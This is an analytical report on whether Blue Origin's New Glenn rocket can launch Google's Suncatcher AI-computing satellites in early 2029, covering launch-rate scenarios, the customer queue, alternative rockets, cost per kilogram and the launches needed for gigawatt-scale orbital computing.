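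The middle case doesn't require a new pad, a new factory or a license change. Blue Origin would only have to use its existing equipment at about the rate it already claims, with two boosters that crews can prepare in 60 days each. A 60-day gap between flights in 2027 is also longer than the 46 days the company had planned between NG-3 and the fourth flight.

In the slow case, the return date would slip by another couple of months and a failure in 2028 would ground New Glenn for half a year, a shorter interruption than the one after the May explosion.

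The fast case needs nearly everything to go right. In 2027 Blue Origin would use all 12 launches it is allowed. In 2028 it would need FAA approval for more launches, at least four boosters if each takes 45 days to prepare, and about 20 new upper stages in addition to those left in storage. A single landing ship would have almost no time for maintenance, because each round trip takes ten days and there would be a launch every 12 days.

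New Glenn would also have to fly 42 times in a row without a failure serious enough to ground it. To have even a 50% chance of doing so, it would need about a 98.4% chance of avoiding such a failure on each flight (0.984⁴² ≈ 0.5), and few rockets are that reliable so early. In the middle case, with 16 flights and a 95% chance each time, the chance of avoiding such a failure throughout is 44%, so it makes sense to allow for a grounding.

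### What other rockets managed

SpaceX launched 165 Falcon rockets in 2025, already more than two a week. The News International's *Blue Origin upgrades new Glenn rocket launch infrastructure to take on SpaceX* (2026) presents Blue Origin's target as a way to compete. But Falcon 9 took a long time to reach a high launch rate, and Ariane 5, the large European rocket that first flew in 1996, was even slower to increase its rate.

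| Calendar year, counting from the debut | Falcon 9 | Ariane 5 | New Glenn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3, 6 or 12 in 2027 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1 | 3, 10 or 30 in 2028 |
| Fifth | 6 | 4 | |

Falcon 9 launched five times in its third and fourth years combined, and Ariane 5 launched twice. Both totals are below even New Glenn's slow case. Falcon 9 first exceeded 12 launches in a year in 2017, seven years after its debut, and Ariane 5 never flew more than seven times in a year.

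Falcon 9's recovery from its pad explosion in September 2016 is more encouraging. SpaceX resumed flights four and a half months later and launched 18 times in 2017, up from eight the year before. But Falcon 9 had already flown 28 times and had other pads to use, while Blue Origin has to recover with a barely tested rocket and a single pad.

These comparisons may underestimate New Glenn. SpaceX was a small company in 2010 and spent much of the next few years redesigning its rocket. Europe was still flying the older Ariane 4 and had less need to hurry with its replacement. Blue Origin has a wealthy owner, a stock of finished stages and plenty of demand, including Amazon's order for 120 launches. It also recovers its boosters, which SpaceX first did in Falcon 9's sixth year.

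Money and demand have not been enough to make Vulcan fly often, though. ULA had sold dozens of Vulcan launches before the rocket's debut, but Vulcan flew only twice in 2024 and once in 2025.

Blue Origin's record against its past forecasts gives another rough check. The job advertisement gives a target of 60 upper stages a year. If the company launched the same share of that number as it has of its past forecasts, New Glenn would fly eight to 11 times in 2028. That is close to the middle case, but the estimate is generous because Blue Origin doesn't plan to reach a rate of 60 a year until the second half of 2028.

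The history of other rockets suggests the slow case, and Blue Origin's hardware the middle one. I estimate a total of about ten launches before 2029, though anything from six to 16 would not be surprising. The fast case is possible, but New Glenn's launch rate would have to rise much faster than Falcon 9's did.

The end of July 2027 will be a good time to check which case New Glenn is following. By then it would have flown twice in the slow case, four times in the middle case and seven times in the fast one, and Google would still have 17 months before its launch window opens. The time between two flights of the same booster will be almost as useful as the number of flights. If Blue Origin cuts that time from 157 days to about 60 without replacing all the engines, it will have removed the tightest limit on its launch rate, and the middle case will look much more likely.

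## Finding Google's place in the launch queue

If New Glenn flies about ten times before 2029, it will not complete all the launches due ahead of Google's, even on a low count. If customers launch strictly in order, Google's satellites would then go up around September 2029. The first-quarter date holds if New Glenn reaches the middle of the three flight rates and its other customers need fewer launches than they have booked. It could also hold at a lower rate if Blue Origin protects Google's slot, but there is no public evidence that it has promised to.

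Customers have publicly ordered at least 148 New Glenn launches, counting only orders with a stated number. Amazon ordered 144 of them.

### Who else is waiting

Amazon is building Amazon Leo, formerly Project Kuiper, a network of 3,236 internet satellites. Blue Origin announced that Amazon ordered 12 New Glenn launches in 2022, to fly over five years, with options for 15 more. By March 2026 Amazon had turned 12 of the options into firm orders, for a total of 24. None of the 24 has flown.

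Amazon also has a deadline. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite networks, required it to have half of its satellites in orbit by mid-2026. In January Amazon asked for another 24 months, citing a shortage of rockets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Seeks FCC Extension of Satellite Deadline, Lacks Rockets* (2026). The FCC gave it more time, as *FCC Grants Amazon Leo a Lifeline on Satellite Rollout* reports, but kept the final deadline of July 2029. Google's quarter ends four months before Amazon, the largest customer in the queue, has to finish its network.

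Amazon may not need all 24 launches by then. heise online's *Amazon needs more time to build its Leo satellite network* lists Amazon's 78 launches on other rockets: 38 on Vulcan, 18 on Ariane 6, 13 on Falcon 9 and nine on Atlas V. With the loads Amazon has been using or planning, those launches would carry about 2,660 satellites, though Vulcan's November failure destroyed 40. That leaves roughly 615 for New Glenn, or 13 launches of 48 satellites each. The number of New Glenn launches needed would rise quickly if Vulcan stayed out of service for long, because Amazon is counting on Vulcan to carry about 1,500 satellites.

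The number of launches AST SpaceMobile has ordered is unknown. Blue Origin called the order a "multi-launch agreement" for BlueBird satellites and, as the Kent Reporter noted, gave no number. AST planned to launch about 60 satellites in 2025 and 2026, but it also uses other rockets. New Glenn has launched only one BlueBird satellite, which was lost on NG-3.

Blue Origin also needs New Glenn for its own Moon landers. The *New Glenn* article listed two flights of the Blue Moon Mark 1 cargo lander, in early 2026 and late 2027, but early 2026 has passed without a launch. Blue Moon Mark 2 will carry astronauts for NASA's Artemis program. CSIS put the lander's first crewed mission in 2029 and described a proposal to move it up to 2028. Blue Origin's original design for Mark 2 relies on refueling in space, so one Moon landing could take several New Glenn launches.

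Another NASA mission could launch close to Google's. *Blue Origin Wins Award for NASA’s Mars Telecommunications Network* (Jewett, 2026) reports that in September NASA awarded Blue Origin up to $700 million to build a communications network at Mars. Launch windows for Mars open about every 26 months, and the one after late 2026 is around the end of 2028. If Blue Origin aims for that window and uses its own rocket, the Mars mission will need New Glenn just before Google does.

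The US military buys launches in two groups, called lanes. Lane 1 is for missions that can accept more risk. A company can bid for them after one successful flight, without the certification that New Glenn still lacks. The Space Force gave Blue Origin a Lane 1 order on the afternoon of May 28, hours before the rocket exploded. Space Systems Command's *Space Force Awards Blue Origin Task Order to Launch National Reconnaissance Mission* (2026) describes it as one launch between October 2027 and March 2028 for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

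Lane 2 is for the most critical missions and does require certification, as Blue Origin's *New Glenn Awarded Critical National Security Space Launch Contract* explains. In 2025, the Space Force expected to give Blue Origin about seven of these missions. It usually orders them about two years before launch, so few are likely to fly before 2029.

The satellite maker EnduroSat joined the queue six days after Google. It reserved two New Glenn launches from Cape Canaveral, starting in 2029, for its customers' satellites, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Launch Is the Constraint* (2026).

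Blue Origin also plans its own communications network, TeraWave, for businesses, data centers and governments. When it announced TeraWave in January 2026, it planned more than 5,000 satellites and a first launch in late 2027. Blue Origin can delay these launches without breaking a promise to an outside customer, so they are the easiest to move.

A few older bookings probably no longer affect the queue. In 2022 Blue Origin also listed the satellite operators Eutelsat, JSAT and Telesat as customers. Telesat has since bought Falcon 9 launches for its internet network, and Eutelsat and JSAT have no public New Glenn launch dates.

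The table gives a low and a high estimate of the launches due before 2029 and during Google's quarter. The Amazon figures are based on the assumption that the company spreads either 13 or 24 launches evenly from early 2027 to July 2029. Many of the other figures are guesses, especially the high ones for TeraWave and AST.

| Customer or program | Launches ordered or planned | Due before 2029 | Due in the first quarter of 2029 |
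|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first generation | 24 | 10 to 18 | 1 or 2 |
| Amazon, order of December 2026 | 120 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| AST SpaceMobile | Several | 2 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Blue Moon Mark 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue Moon Mark 2 | Unknown | 0 to 3 | 0 or 1 |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lane 2 military missions | About 7 expected | 0 to 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Mars network | Unconfirmed | 0 or 1 | 0 |
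| TeraWave | Unknown | 0 to 6 | 0 or 1 |
| EnduroSat | 2 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **15 to 38** | **2 to 10** |

### Amazon's order of December 2026

On December 3, two weeks after Google's announcement, Amazon (2026) ordered 120 more New Glenn launches, 50 on the 7x2 and 70 on the larger 9x4. The first will fly in 2029. Amazon is the first customer for the 9x4, according to *Amazon Buys 120 Blue Origin Rocket Launches to Put 5,000+ Leo Satellites* (Faisal, 2026). NASA's contract also covers the 9x4, but only as an option for future missions.

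Amazon's summary of the deal gives a start date but no end date. Even if New Glenn flew only for Amazon, the order would take ten years at 12 launches a year, or four years at 30.

The launches will carry more than 5,000 satellites, some for a second-generation internet network and others to connect directly to mobile phones. The new satellites seem to be much bigger than the first generation. The same 120 flights would carry 7,300 first-generation satellites, with 48 on each 7x2 and 70 on each 9x4. Amazon expects to fit only a little over 5,000 of the new ones, so each must take up nearly 50% more capacity.

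Amazon says it chose New Glenn mainly because the rocket can carry more of its satellites per flight than any other it uses, and because reusing the booster should reduce the cost of launching each satellite. Amazon also wants to launch more often. *Amazon Commits To 120 Additional New Glenn Launches* (Aviation Week, 2026) notes that the company secured this capacity while the industry was short of rockets, and *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin* (Neenan, 2026) links that shortage to the delays in Amazon's first network.

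The deal includes launch and manufacturing facilities dedicated to Amazon, including a new launch pad, according to Faisal. In the long run, that pad would help other customers by taking Amazon's flights off the shared ones. But Blue Origin is unlikely to finish another pad by early 2029, and the work could take engineers away from getting the 7x2 to fly regularly.

The 24 old launches probably matter more to Google's date than the 120 new ones, because Amazon has to finish its first network by July 2029. It would gain little by launching second-generation satellites in January while first-generation ones were still on the ground.

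### Will the slot hold?

Suppose Blue Origin flies its customers strictly in the order their launches are due. If D launches are due before Google's, L have flown by the end of 2028, and there are g days between launches in 2029, Google's satellites go up roughly

(D + 1 − L) × g days after January 1, 2029

A result of 90 or less means Google launches by the end of its quarter. A negative result means New Glenn completes the launches ahead of Google early, so Google can launch on its chosen date.

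With 15 launches ahead of Google and ten of them flown by the end of 2028, Google gets the sixth launch of 2029. If launches are 45 days apart, that launch comes 270 days into the year, in late September. The table shows the same calculation for the other flight rates.

| Flight rate | Launches before 2029 | Days between launches in 2029 | With 15 launches ahead of Google | With 38 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
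| Slow | 6 | 60 | August 2030 | 2034 |
| Between slow and middle | 10 | 45 | September 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Middle | 16 | 30 | On time | November 2030 |
| Fast | 42 | 12 | On time | On time |

In the slow case, Google would launch about 17 months after the end of its quarter, even with only 15 launches ahead of it. In the middle case, it would launch on time with 15 launches ahead of it but 20 months late with 38. With 38 ahead, it would launch on time only in the fast case.

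The latest dates are unrealistic because the companies would change their plans rather than wait until 2034. Blue Origin would postpone TeraWave, AST would put more satellites on other rockets, and Amazon would ask the FCC for still more time. The shorter queue is more realistic, so a delay of around half a year is more plausible than one of several years.

However, Amazon's experience shows that delays can grow. In its request to the FCC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Wants More Time to Hit LEO Launch Milestone*, the company described backlogs that "ballooned" when further problems held up later missions. A grounding has this effect because satellites keep arriving while all launches are stopped. In the middle case, two months without flights leaves two more loads waiting at Cape Canaveral when New Glenn returns.

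A strict queue also doesn't apply if Blue Origin has reserved a rocket for Google. Even in the slow case, New Glenn flies once or twice in the first quarter of 2029, and Google needs only one of those flights, so its mission could launch on time even if a dozen others were late. At low flight rates, the date therefore depends mostly on which customer Blue Origin puts first.

### Who flies first

Launch companies rarely fly customers in the order they signed. A contract usually starts with a launch period of about three months, which is what Google has. As the date approaches, the two sides narrow that to a month and then to a day. Either side can usually postpone. After a very long delay, the customer may be able to cancel and recover some of its money, but contracts often excuse delays that follow a rocket failure or a government demand. A penalty clause may therefore give Google little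 protection in the situations most likely to delay New Glenn.

Government missions can go ahead of commercial ones. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, federal agencies can give a contract a priority rating, and the company must fill rated orders first when they conflict with others. Under US law, the government should not push a scheduled commercial launch off a federal site except for "imperative national need". Even so, Amazon named priority for government launches as one cause of its delays, according to SendTech Times.

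The reconnaissance launch's window closes nine months before Google's quarter begins, so the two should compete only if New Glenn falls most of a year behind. A Mars mission at the end of 2028 would compete more directly, because missing its departure could delay it by two years, while Google can reach its orbit on any day of the year.

But ESCAPADE launched late even though its deadline depended on the positions of the planets. NASA planned to launch the two Mars probes in October 2024, and problems in developing New Glenn delayed them by more than a year, ThePrint reported.

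Launch order often depends on whose satellites are ready, because a launch company with a rocket on the pad would rather fly a finished satellite than wait for an unfinished one. Amazon can build up to 30 satellites a week, and in March it had six complete loads of them stacked in Florida. If Google is late, Amazon can therefore take its place at short notice.

That also makes Amazon an ideal customer to trade places with. Its loads are nearly interchangeable, so if Google needs an extra month, Amazon could fly early and give Google its own later slot. A customer with 144 launches loses very little when one moves back a few weeks. The exception is the first half of 2029, when every load may count toward the FCC deadline.

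Jeff Bezos also founded both Amazon and Blue Origin. He owns Blue Origin and is Amazon's largest individual shareholder. Google has fair reason to worry about this, particularly because it competes with Amazon in cloud computing. But Blue Origin has a strong commercial reason to treat Google well. Amazon accounts for nearly all the launches in orders whose size is public, and Blue Origin needs to show other buyers that they won't always come second. Google could also become a much bigger customer if Suncatcher works.

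Google's dedicated flight and launch quarter are public, but most of the other facts that would settle its place in the queue are private. Nothing public suggests the launch has a government priority rating, and outsiders don't know whether Google has a reserved rocket, whether Blue Origin can move the flight without paying, when Google may back out, or what happens to its place if the satellites are late.

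### If New Glenn is late

Google could wait for New Glenn, switch to another rocket or divide the satellites among smaller rockets. Switching would be much easier if Google designed the satellites from the start to fit more than one rocket. The main obstacle is fairing width, since New Glenn's fairing is seven meters across and those of Falcon 9, Falcon Heavy and Vulcan are a little over five.

Falcon 9 is technically the safest replacement, and SpaceX regularly uses it to take satellites to sun-synchronous orbit from California. But SpaceX has told several satellite operators that Falcon 9 is fully booked into 2028 or 2029, according to Nexithon Technologies. Nexithon is a small business site, so its report should be treated with some caution. SpaceX can also make room when it wants to, because most of its launches carry its own Starlink satellites. Amazon was able to buy ten extra Falcon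 9 launches in late 2025.

The flat two-tonne satellite used earlier to estimate New Glenn's load would have to be folded differently to fit Falcon 9. It measures 4 by 4.5 meters when folded, or about 6 meters from corner to corner. Falcon 9 has room for a circle only 4.6 meters wide, which limits a square satellite to about 3.25 meters on each side. The same panels and radiators would need many more folds, and the folded satellite's thickness would grow from 84 cm to about 1.5 meters. Four would fit in the 6.7-meter cylindrical part of the fairing, and together they would weigh eight tonnes, within the rocket's limit of about ten.

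One Falcon 9 could therefore carry a small version of the mission. But folding the satellites into a narrower shape would require more hinges that can jam, and Google would have to repeat the vibration tests and build new hardware to hold and release the satellites. This might take a year or more if Google started after finishing the design, but far less if it chose the narrower shape now. The satellites might then be heavier and more complicated than New Glenn requires.

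Falcon Heavy is in service and lifts far more than Falcon 9, but it normally uses the same fairing. Google would therefore have to refold the satellites, as it would for Falcon 9, and could still fit only about four. The extra lift would help if each satellite weighed four tonnes instead of two. SpaceX has developed a longer fairing, mainly for military payloads, which could hold a few more satellites. Falcon Heavy rarely flies, and Google would probably have to book about two years ahead.

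Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would avoid the width problem because it is nine meters across. Neenan's outlet, Broadband Breakfast, reported that SpaceX caught a returning Starship stage with the launch tower's arms in November 2026. Google has been a SpaceX investor since 2015, so the two companies can do business, but a firm Starship date for early 2029 would be hard to get. SpaceX needs the rocket for Starlink, NASA's Moon program and its own computing satellites, which would compete with Google's. Google would also have to redesign the way its satellites leave the rocket.

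Vulcan is the weakest backup at the moment. ULA is still investigating the November failure, and it had already committed to 38 launches for Amazon and many military missions. Vulcan and New Glenn also both use the BE-4 engine, so a new fault in it could ground both rockets at once. If Vulcan returns to regular service in 2027, it could carry a larger load than Falcon 9, but Google would still have to refold the satellites to fit.

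Splitting the satellites between two Falcon 9s would reduce an important risk, because a failure would destroy only half of them. The second rocket would have to reach almost exactly the same orbital plane as the first, and its satellites would then have to catch up with the others and join the formation, but this is manageable. Turning an orbit by a tenth of a degree takes a velocity change of about 13 m/s, and satellites in the same plane can close a gap by flying slightly lower, and therefore faster, for a few days or weeks. However, two Falcon 9s might cost about $150 million, while the *New Glenn* article estimates $68 million to $110 million for one New Glenn.

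The shared flights that took Google's prototype to orbit won't solve the problem. SpaceX is winding them down, according to Nexithon Technologies, and most places on board are too small for satellites weighing several tonnes.

Waiting will usually be the better choice if New Glenn is only a few months late, because changing rockets could take a year or more and Google has no paying customers depending on the satellites. Changing makes sense if New Glenn is grounded for a long time again, or if it is flying so rarely by the summer of 2027 that a delay of more than a year looks likely. At that point Google would have barely enough time for a redesign, which would help only if another company had a rocket available. Before then, the cheapest protection would be to keep the satellites narrow enough to fit a second rocket and buy an option on a launch.

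### If the satellites are late

The satellites may delay the mission even if the rocket doesn't, and Amazon's experience is worrying here too. Broadband Breakfast reports that Amazon's two prototype satellites reached orbit after 12 months of launch delays, and that the company then spent another nine months on "unexpected reengineering". If Google's two test satellites fly at the end of 2027 and lead to nine months of redesign, the design won't be settled until about October 2028, leaving only three months to build, test and ship the satellites. Google could start building some parts earlier, but it would have to replace any that the test flight proved wrong.

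Delays to the satellites and the rocket overlap, so the launch date depends on whichever is ready last. If the satellites are ready in June 2029 but New Glenn has no place for Google until September, the mission launches in September. A late rocket could help Google by giving its engineers time to finish testing.

It could also make the cause of a delay hard for outsiders to identify. The side that asks for more time may have to pay for it, so each has a reason to keep quiet and hope the other asks first. An announcement that Google's launch was delayed because of New Glenn would therefore not prove that the satellites were ready.

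## Testing whether heavy-lift capacity limits AI computing in orbit

Google's 2029 mission needs one launch, and no company is known to have rack-sized AI satellites waiting to launch, so New Glenn's long queue does not show that a shortage of rockets is holding back AI computing in orbit. Launch capacity matters far more for the larger deployments that might follow. Putting a gigawatt of computing in orbit, about as much as in the largest AI data center on the ground, would take hundreds or thousands of New Glenn flights.

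People who call launch the bottleneck may be making any of these claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Launches are scarce now.** Good evidence would be finished satellites waiting for rockets, steeply rising prices, or customers paying extra to fly sooner.
- **Launches cost too much.** The test is whether a computer in orbit, including the satellite around it, can compete on price with one on the ground.
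- **Launches will cap orbital computing at scale.** Showing this takes a calculation of how much mass rockets would have to lift, and evidence that companies could build and pay for that many satellites.

### The shortage today

Companies that need many launches face a shortage of rockets. Aviation Week describes a global space industry "struggling with rocket supply", and Amazon had six loads of finished satellites stacked in Florida in March, which is direct evidence of the shortage.

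But Amazon had contracts for 102 launches when it asked the FCC for more time, according to Behind the Black's *Amazon buys ten more launches from SpaceX*. It was short of rockets that flew often, because 80 of those launches were on Ariane 6, Vulcan and New Glenn, which all made their first flights in 2024 or 2025.

SpaceX has such a rocket, but it uses most of its launches for its own Starlink satellites. The shortage is therefore mainly of launches that other companies can buy, and it could get worse even as the total number of launches grows. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* reports that SpaceX warned investors it might put its own "orbital compute goals" ahead of new government work. Google therefore can't assume it would get priority either.

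Launch prices show less strain. SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 launch has risen from $62 million in 2016 to $74 million, more slowly than inflation. List prices are weak evidence because large customers negotiate, but a severe shortage would probably have pushed list prices up faster.

The shortage of heavy-lift capacity has hardly affected AI computing in orbit so far. Google's prototype went up on a shared flight, and the company still lacks a finished satellite with the computing capacity of a server rack, which it needs for the next step.

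### Why Google may have booked New Glenn

Google's booking may be a sign that heavy-lift capacity is scarce. Google committed to New Glenn more than two years ahead, while the rocket was grounded, and Amazon ordered 120 launches on it two weeks later. Google could have waited a few months to see whether New Glenn returned to flight safely. It may have feared losing a place in 2029, although Blue Origin may also have offered a good price to customers who signed before the return flight.

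The lead time is ordinary. The Space Force also orders launches about two years ahead, and engineers need to know early which rocket they are designing for. Google will not fly its two test satellites until 2027, so early 2029 is about as soon as it could use a heavy rocket anyway.

Amazon's order is better evidence that launch capacity is scarce, but it is for internet and phone satellites rather than AI. Amazon (2026) says the deal more than doubles its contracted launch capacity. Amazon has already missed a deadline for lack of rockets, so it has good reason to buy early. Google bought one flight, which Beals calls Suncatcher's "first" heavy-lift launch without announcing a second.

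Google may also want a supplier besides SpaceX, which is becoming a direct competitor. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch one million data center satellites, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Spacex ipo details*, and it has told investors it could start deploying AI computing satellites as early as 2028. SpaceX may therefore be slow to find room for Google's satellites, especially if both companies need the same rocket.

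Google's stake in SpaceX complicates this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Google owned 6.11% of the company at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026). At the $2 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking, that would be worth $122 billion. Google would profit if SpaceX came to dominate computing in orbit. But the stake gives Google little say over who flies first, since Elon Musk was set to control 85% of the votes after SpaceX's listing, according to Semafor. SpaceX launched the prototype, so Google is clearly still willing to use it.

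Blue Origin is a potential competitor too. Jeff Bezos predicted in October 2025 that companies would build gigawatt data centers in space within 10 to 20 years. In March 2026 Blue Origin applied to the FCC for a network of up to 51,600 computing satellites, called Project Sunrise. According to The Express Tribune, the startup Starcloud is also working on orbital data centers, but it doesn't have its own rocket.

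Google would depend on a rival whether it chose SpaceX or Blue Origin, but having both available is better because each could lose Google's business to the other. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put SpaceX's profit margins as high as 75% and expect competitors such as Blue Origin to reduce them. If Suncatcher grows beyond experiments, Google will need many cheap launches, and one early order is a fairly inexpensive way to help a second heavy rocket enter the market.

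The booking is weak evidence of a shortage of heavy-lift capacity, because an ordinary lead time and the wish for a second supplier explain it well. An order for dozens of launches or a large payment to reserve a rocket would be much stronger evidence. If Google wants a second supplier, it will probably divide its later launches between the two companies.

### What it costs to launch a kilogram

Blue Origin does not publish a price for New Glenn. The best recent clue is Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026), which summarizes an Ars Technica report that Amazon's 120 launches could cost more than $10 billion. A total of $10 billion would average about $83 million per launch, across a mixture of 7x2 and 9x4 flights. This is only a rough guide, because the total may include some of the new buildings and the pad that come with the deal.

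The Falcon 9 price below comes from SpaceX's service sheet, as quoted in *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study of the engineering and cost limits on computing in space. The figures for Google's orbit use the payloads estimated earlier for a flight from Florida with a 30-degree turn, and a payload of about ten tonnes for Falcon 9.

| Rocket | Price of one launch | Per kilogram to LEO | Per kilogram to Google's orbit |
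|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | $74 million | $3,360 | About $7,400 |
| New Glenn 7x2 | $68 million to $110 million | $1,500 to $2,400 | $2,300 to $3,700 |
| New Glenn, average for Amazon's order | About $83 million | About $1,400 | About $2,100 |

All of these figures assume a full rocket. The 7x2 figures also assume that the 7x2 lifts its advertised 45 tonnes to LEO. If it can lift only 30 tonnes, its price per kilogram to Google's orbit would be about $4,000 to $6,500.

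Price per kilogram hardly matters for a single experiment, because Google will pay for the whole rocket whether or not the payload fills it, and $83 million is a small sum for a company of its size. Still, New Glenn is probably cheaper per kilogram than Falcon 9, which could be another reason Google chose it.

### Google's $200 threshold

Google's 2025 paper puts the price at which large-scale computing in orbit starts to make sense at about $200 per kilogram to LEO. SpaceX and others had already used the figure as the point where launch might stop being the main cost of ambitious space projects. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues test it by spreading the launch cost of a satellite over its working life:

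launch cost per kilowatt per year = price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt / years in service

The Suncatcher paper's best example is a version of SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini satellite. It weighs 575 kg, supplies an estimated 28 kW, or about 20 kg per kilowatt, and lasts about five years. At $200 per kilogram, launching it would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year. American data centers pay roughly $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity, so launch would cost about as much as electricity does on the ground.

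Launch costs more per kilowatt if the satellites produce less power per kilogram. At 30 watts per kilogram, near the lower end of the earlier estimate for Google's satellites, each kilowatt requires about 33 kg of satellite, and the launch cost at $200 per kilogram rises to about $1,330 a year. At New Glenn's estimated price to Google's orbit, the launch cost would be more than $15,000 a year, at least five times the cost of the most expensive electricity in the comparison.

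The threshold of $200 per kilogram is for LEO in general, but the satellites have to reach a dawn-dusk orbit. New Glenn can probably carry a third less payload to that orbit, which would raise the price to $300 per kilogram. The comparison with electricity would still hold, but with less margin.

The paper gets to $200 with a learning curve, a rule of thumb under which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount produced doubles. For SpaceX's history, from its small Falcon 1 rocket to Falcon Heavy, the authors find a fall of about 20% for every doubling of the mass launched. They start from Falcon Heavy's introduction, at about $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched in total:

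price = $1,800 × 0.8^(log₂(M / 400))

Here M is the total mass launched so far, in tonnes. Lowering the price from $1,800 to $200 takes almost ten doublings of M, or about 370,000 more tonnes. Starship could launch that in about 1,800 flights carrying 200 tonnes each, or 180 flights a year for ten years. With 104,000 tonnes, a little over a quarter as much, the price would still fall to about $300.

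The mass needed is very sensitive to the learning rate. Other reasonable choices of data give rates between 18% and 24%, according to the paper. With the same formula, the mass needed is about 860,000 tonnes at 18% and 100,000 tonnes at 24%, a more than eightfold difference.

Recent prices also don't fit the curve. SpaceX told investors it had launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023, so its total must be well above that. The formula gives a price below $700 per kilogram for that much mass, but Falcon 9's list price is still almost five times as high.

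Profit may explain much of the gap. If SpaceX keeps 75% of the list price as profit, its cost is about $840 per kilogram, not far above the curve. The curve may describe SpaceX's costs fairly well but not its prices. In that case, cheap launches for Google will depend on competition as well as the number of flights.

The paper's other method adds up the likely costs of a future Starship. If each part flies ten times, SpaceX's cost might fall to $60 per kilogram or less, and a 75% margin would bring the price to just under $250. The cost can't fall below about $8 per kilogram, which is the cost of fuel alone. This estimate doesn't rely on the learning curve, but it assumes that SpaceX routinely reuses both stages.

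New Glenn is suitable for Google's experiment, but it almost certainly can't reach the $200 per kilogram in Google's long-term plan unless Blue Origin finds a way to recover the upper stage, which is currently discarded on every flight. At that price, a launch carrying 45 tonnes would have to cost no more than $9 million, including a new upper stage with two engines. The limit for the 9x4 would be $14 million, including a new upper stage with four engines.

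The forecast is also partly circular. According to the paper, launch prices are unlikely to keep falling without large customers other than SpaceX, one of which could be orbital AI. But large-scale orbital computing would itself require cheap launches. On the paper's price curve, launching the 370,000 tonnes would cost about $110 billion, or about $290 per kilogram on average, because most of the mass goes up after the price has fallen. Large AI companies could afford that over a decade, but someone would have to start buying launches long before the price reached the threshold.

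### The cost of the satellite

The paper describes its analysis as a check on launch costs, and its comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts launch and construction into the same test:

(launch price per kg + building cost per kg) × kg per kilowatt ≤ ground cost per kilowatt

The ground cost, which he puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, covers a data center's buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. It excludes chips, which data centers need on the ground or in orbit. If satellites need 40 kg for each kilowatt their chips use, launch and construction together can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for an orbital data center to match the ground cost.

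New Glenn's estimated price to LEO is already above that range, even without the cost of the satellite. If the launch price fell to $200 per kilogram, $50 to $800 per kilogram would be left for the satellite. A traditional television satellite can cost more than $25,000 per kilogram. Mass production makes satellites much cheaper, as SpaceX has shown with Starlink, but $50 per kilogram is closer to the price of ordinary machinery than to that of spacecraft.

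The test is slightly biased against orbit because it leaves out the electricity that a data center on the ground has to buy. Five years of electricity at the prices in Google's paper would add about $2,850 to $15,000 per kilowatt to the cost of the ground data center. The allowance for launch and construction would then be about $320 to $1,375 per kilogram.

Data centers on the ground have other advantages. Their buildings and electrical equipment can last for decades, while Google plans for satellites that last five years. Some satellites will also fail early. Turyshev calculates that if 10% are lost each year, each year of delivered computing costs about 27% more than it would with no losses. If 20% are lost each year, it costs 58% more.

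Launches currently cost far too much for orbital computing to compete on price. A launch price of $200 per kilogram would remove that obstacle, but expensive satellites could still keep most computing on the ground.

### How many launches a gigawatt would take

The number of launches needed depends on how much power each kilogram of satellite supplies and how many kilograms fit on a rocket:

launches = power / (specific power × payload per launch)

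At 100 watts per kilogram, a gigawatt of satellites has a mass of 10,000 tonnes. A rocket that carries 35 tonnes per launch would need about 286 launches. At 30 watts per kilogram, the mass is about 33,300 tonnes and the rocket would need about 950 launches. Blue Origin has asked the FAA to allow 50 launches a year from pad 36A. At that rate, the launches would take roughly six years in the first case and 19 in the second.

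The lower specific power is more realistic. Turyshev assumes 100 watts per kilogram for solar panels without radiators, structure or computers. His complete satellites weigh 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of chip power, which is 17 to 29 watts per kilogram. The Starlink satellite in Google's example supplies about 49 watts per kilogram, but it doesn't carry a rack of AI chips.

The table gives the number of launches needed for one gigawatt. The New Glenn payloads are the earlier estimates for Google's orbit, minus two tonnes for the hardware that holds the satellites. Google's paper assumes Starship will carry 200 tonnes to LEO. That corresponds to about 150 tonnes in a dawn-dusk orbit, according to the rocket equation, if the empty ship also weighs about 150 tonnes.

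| Rocket | Satellites per launch | At 100 W/kg | At 30 W/kg | At 17 W/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Glenn 7x2, if it lifts only 30 tonnes to LEO | 15 tonnes | 670 | 2,200 | 3,900 |
| New Glenn 7x2, as advertised | 28 tonnes | 360 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Illustrative heavy-lift rocket | 35 tonnes | 286 | 950 | 1,700 |
| New Glenn 9x4, as advertised | 45 tonnes | 220 | 740 | 1,300 |
| Starship, as planned | 150 tonnes | 67 | 220 | 390 |

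The largest AI data center operating on the ground is Colossus 2, built by the AI business that is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that Colossus 2's computers can draw 946 megawatts. Matching that capacity in orbit would take about 270 launches carrying 35 tonnes each at 100 watts per kilogram, or about 900 launches at 30 watts per kilogram.

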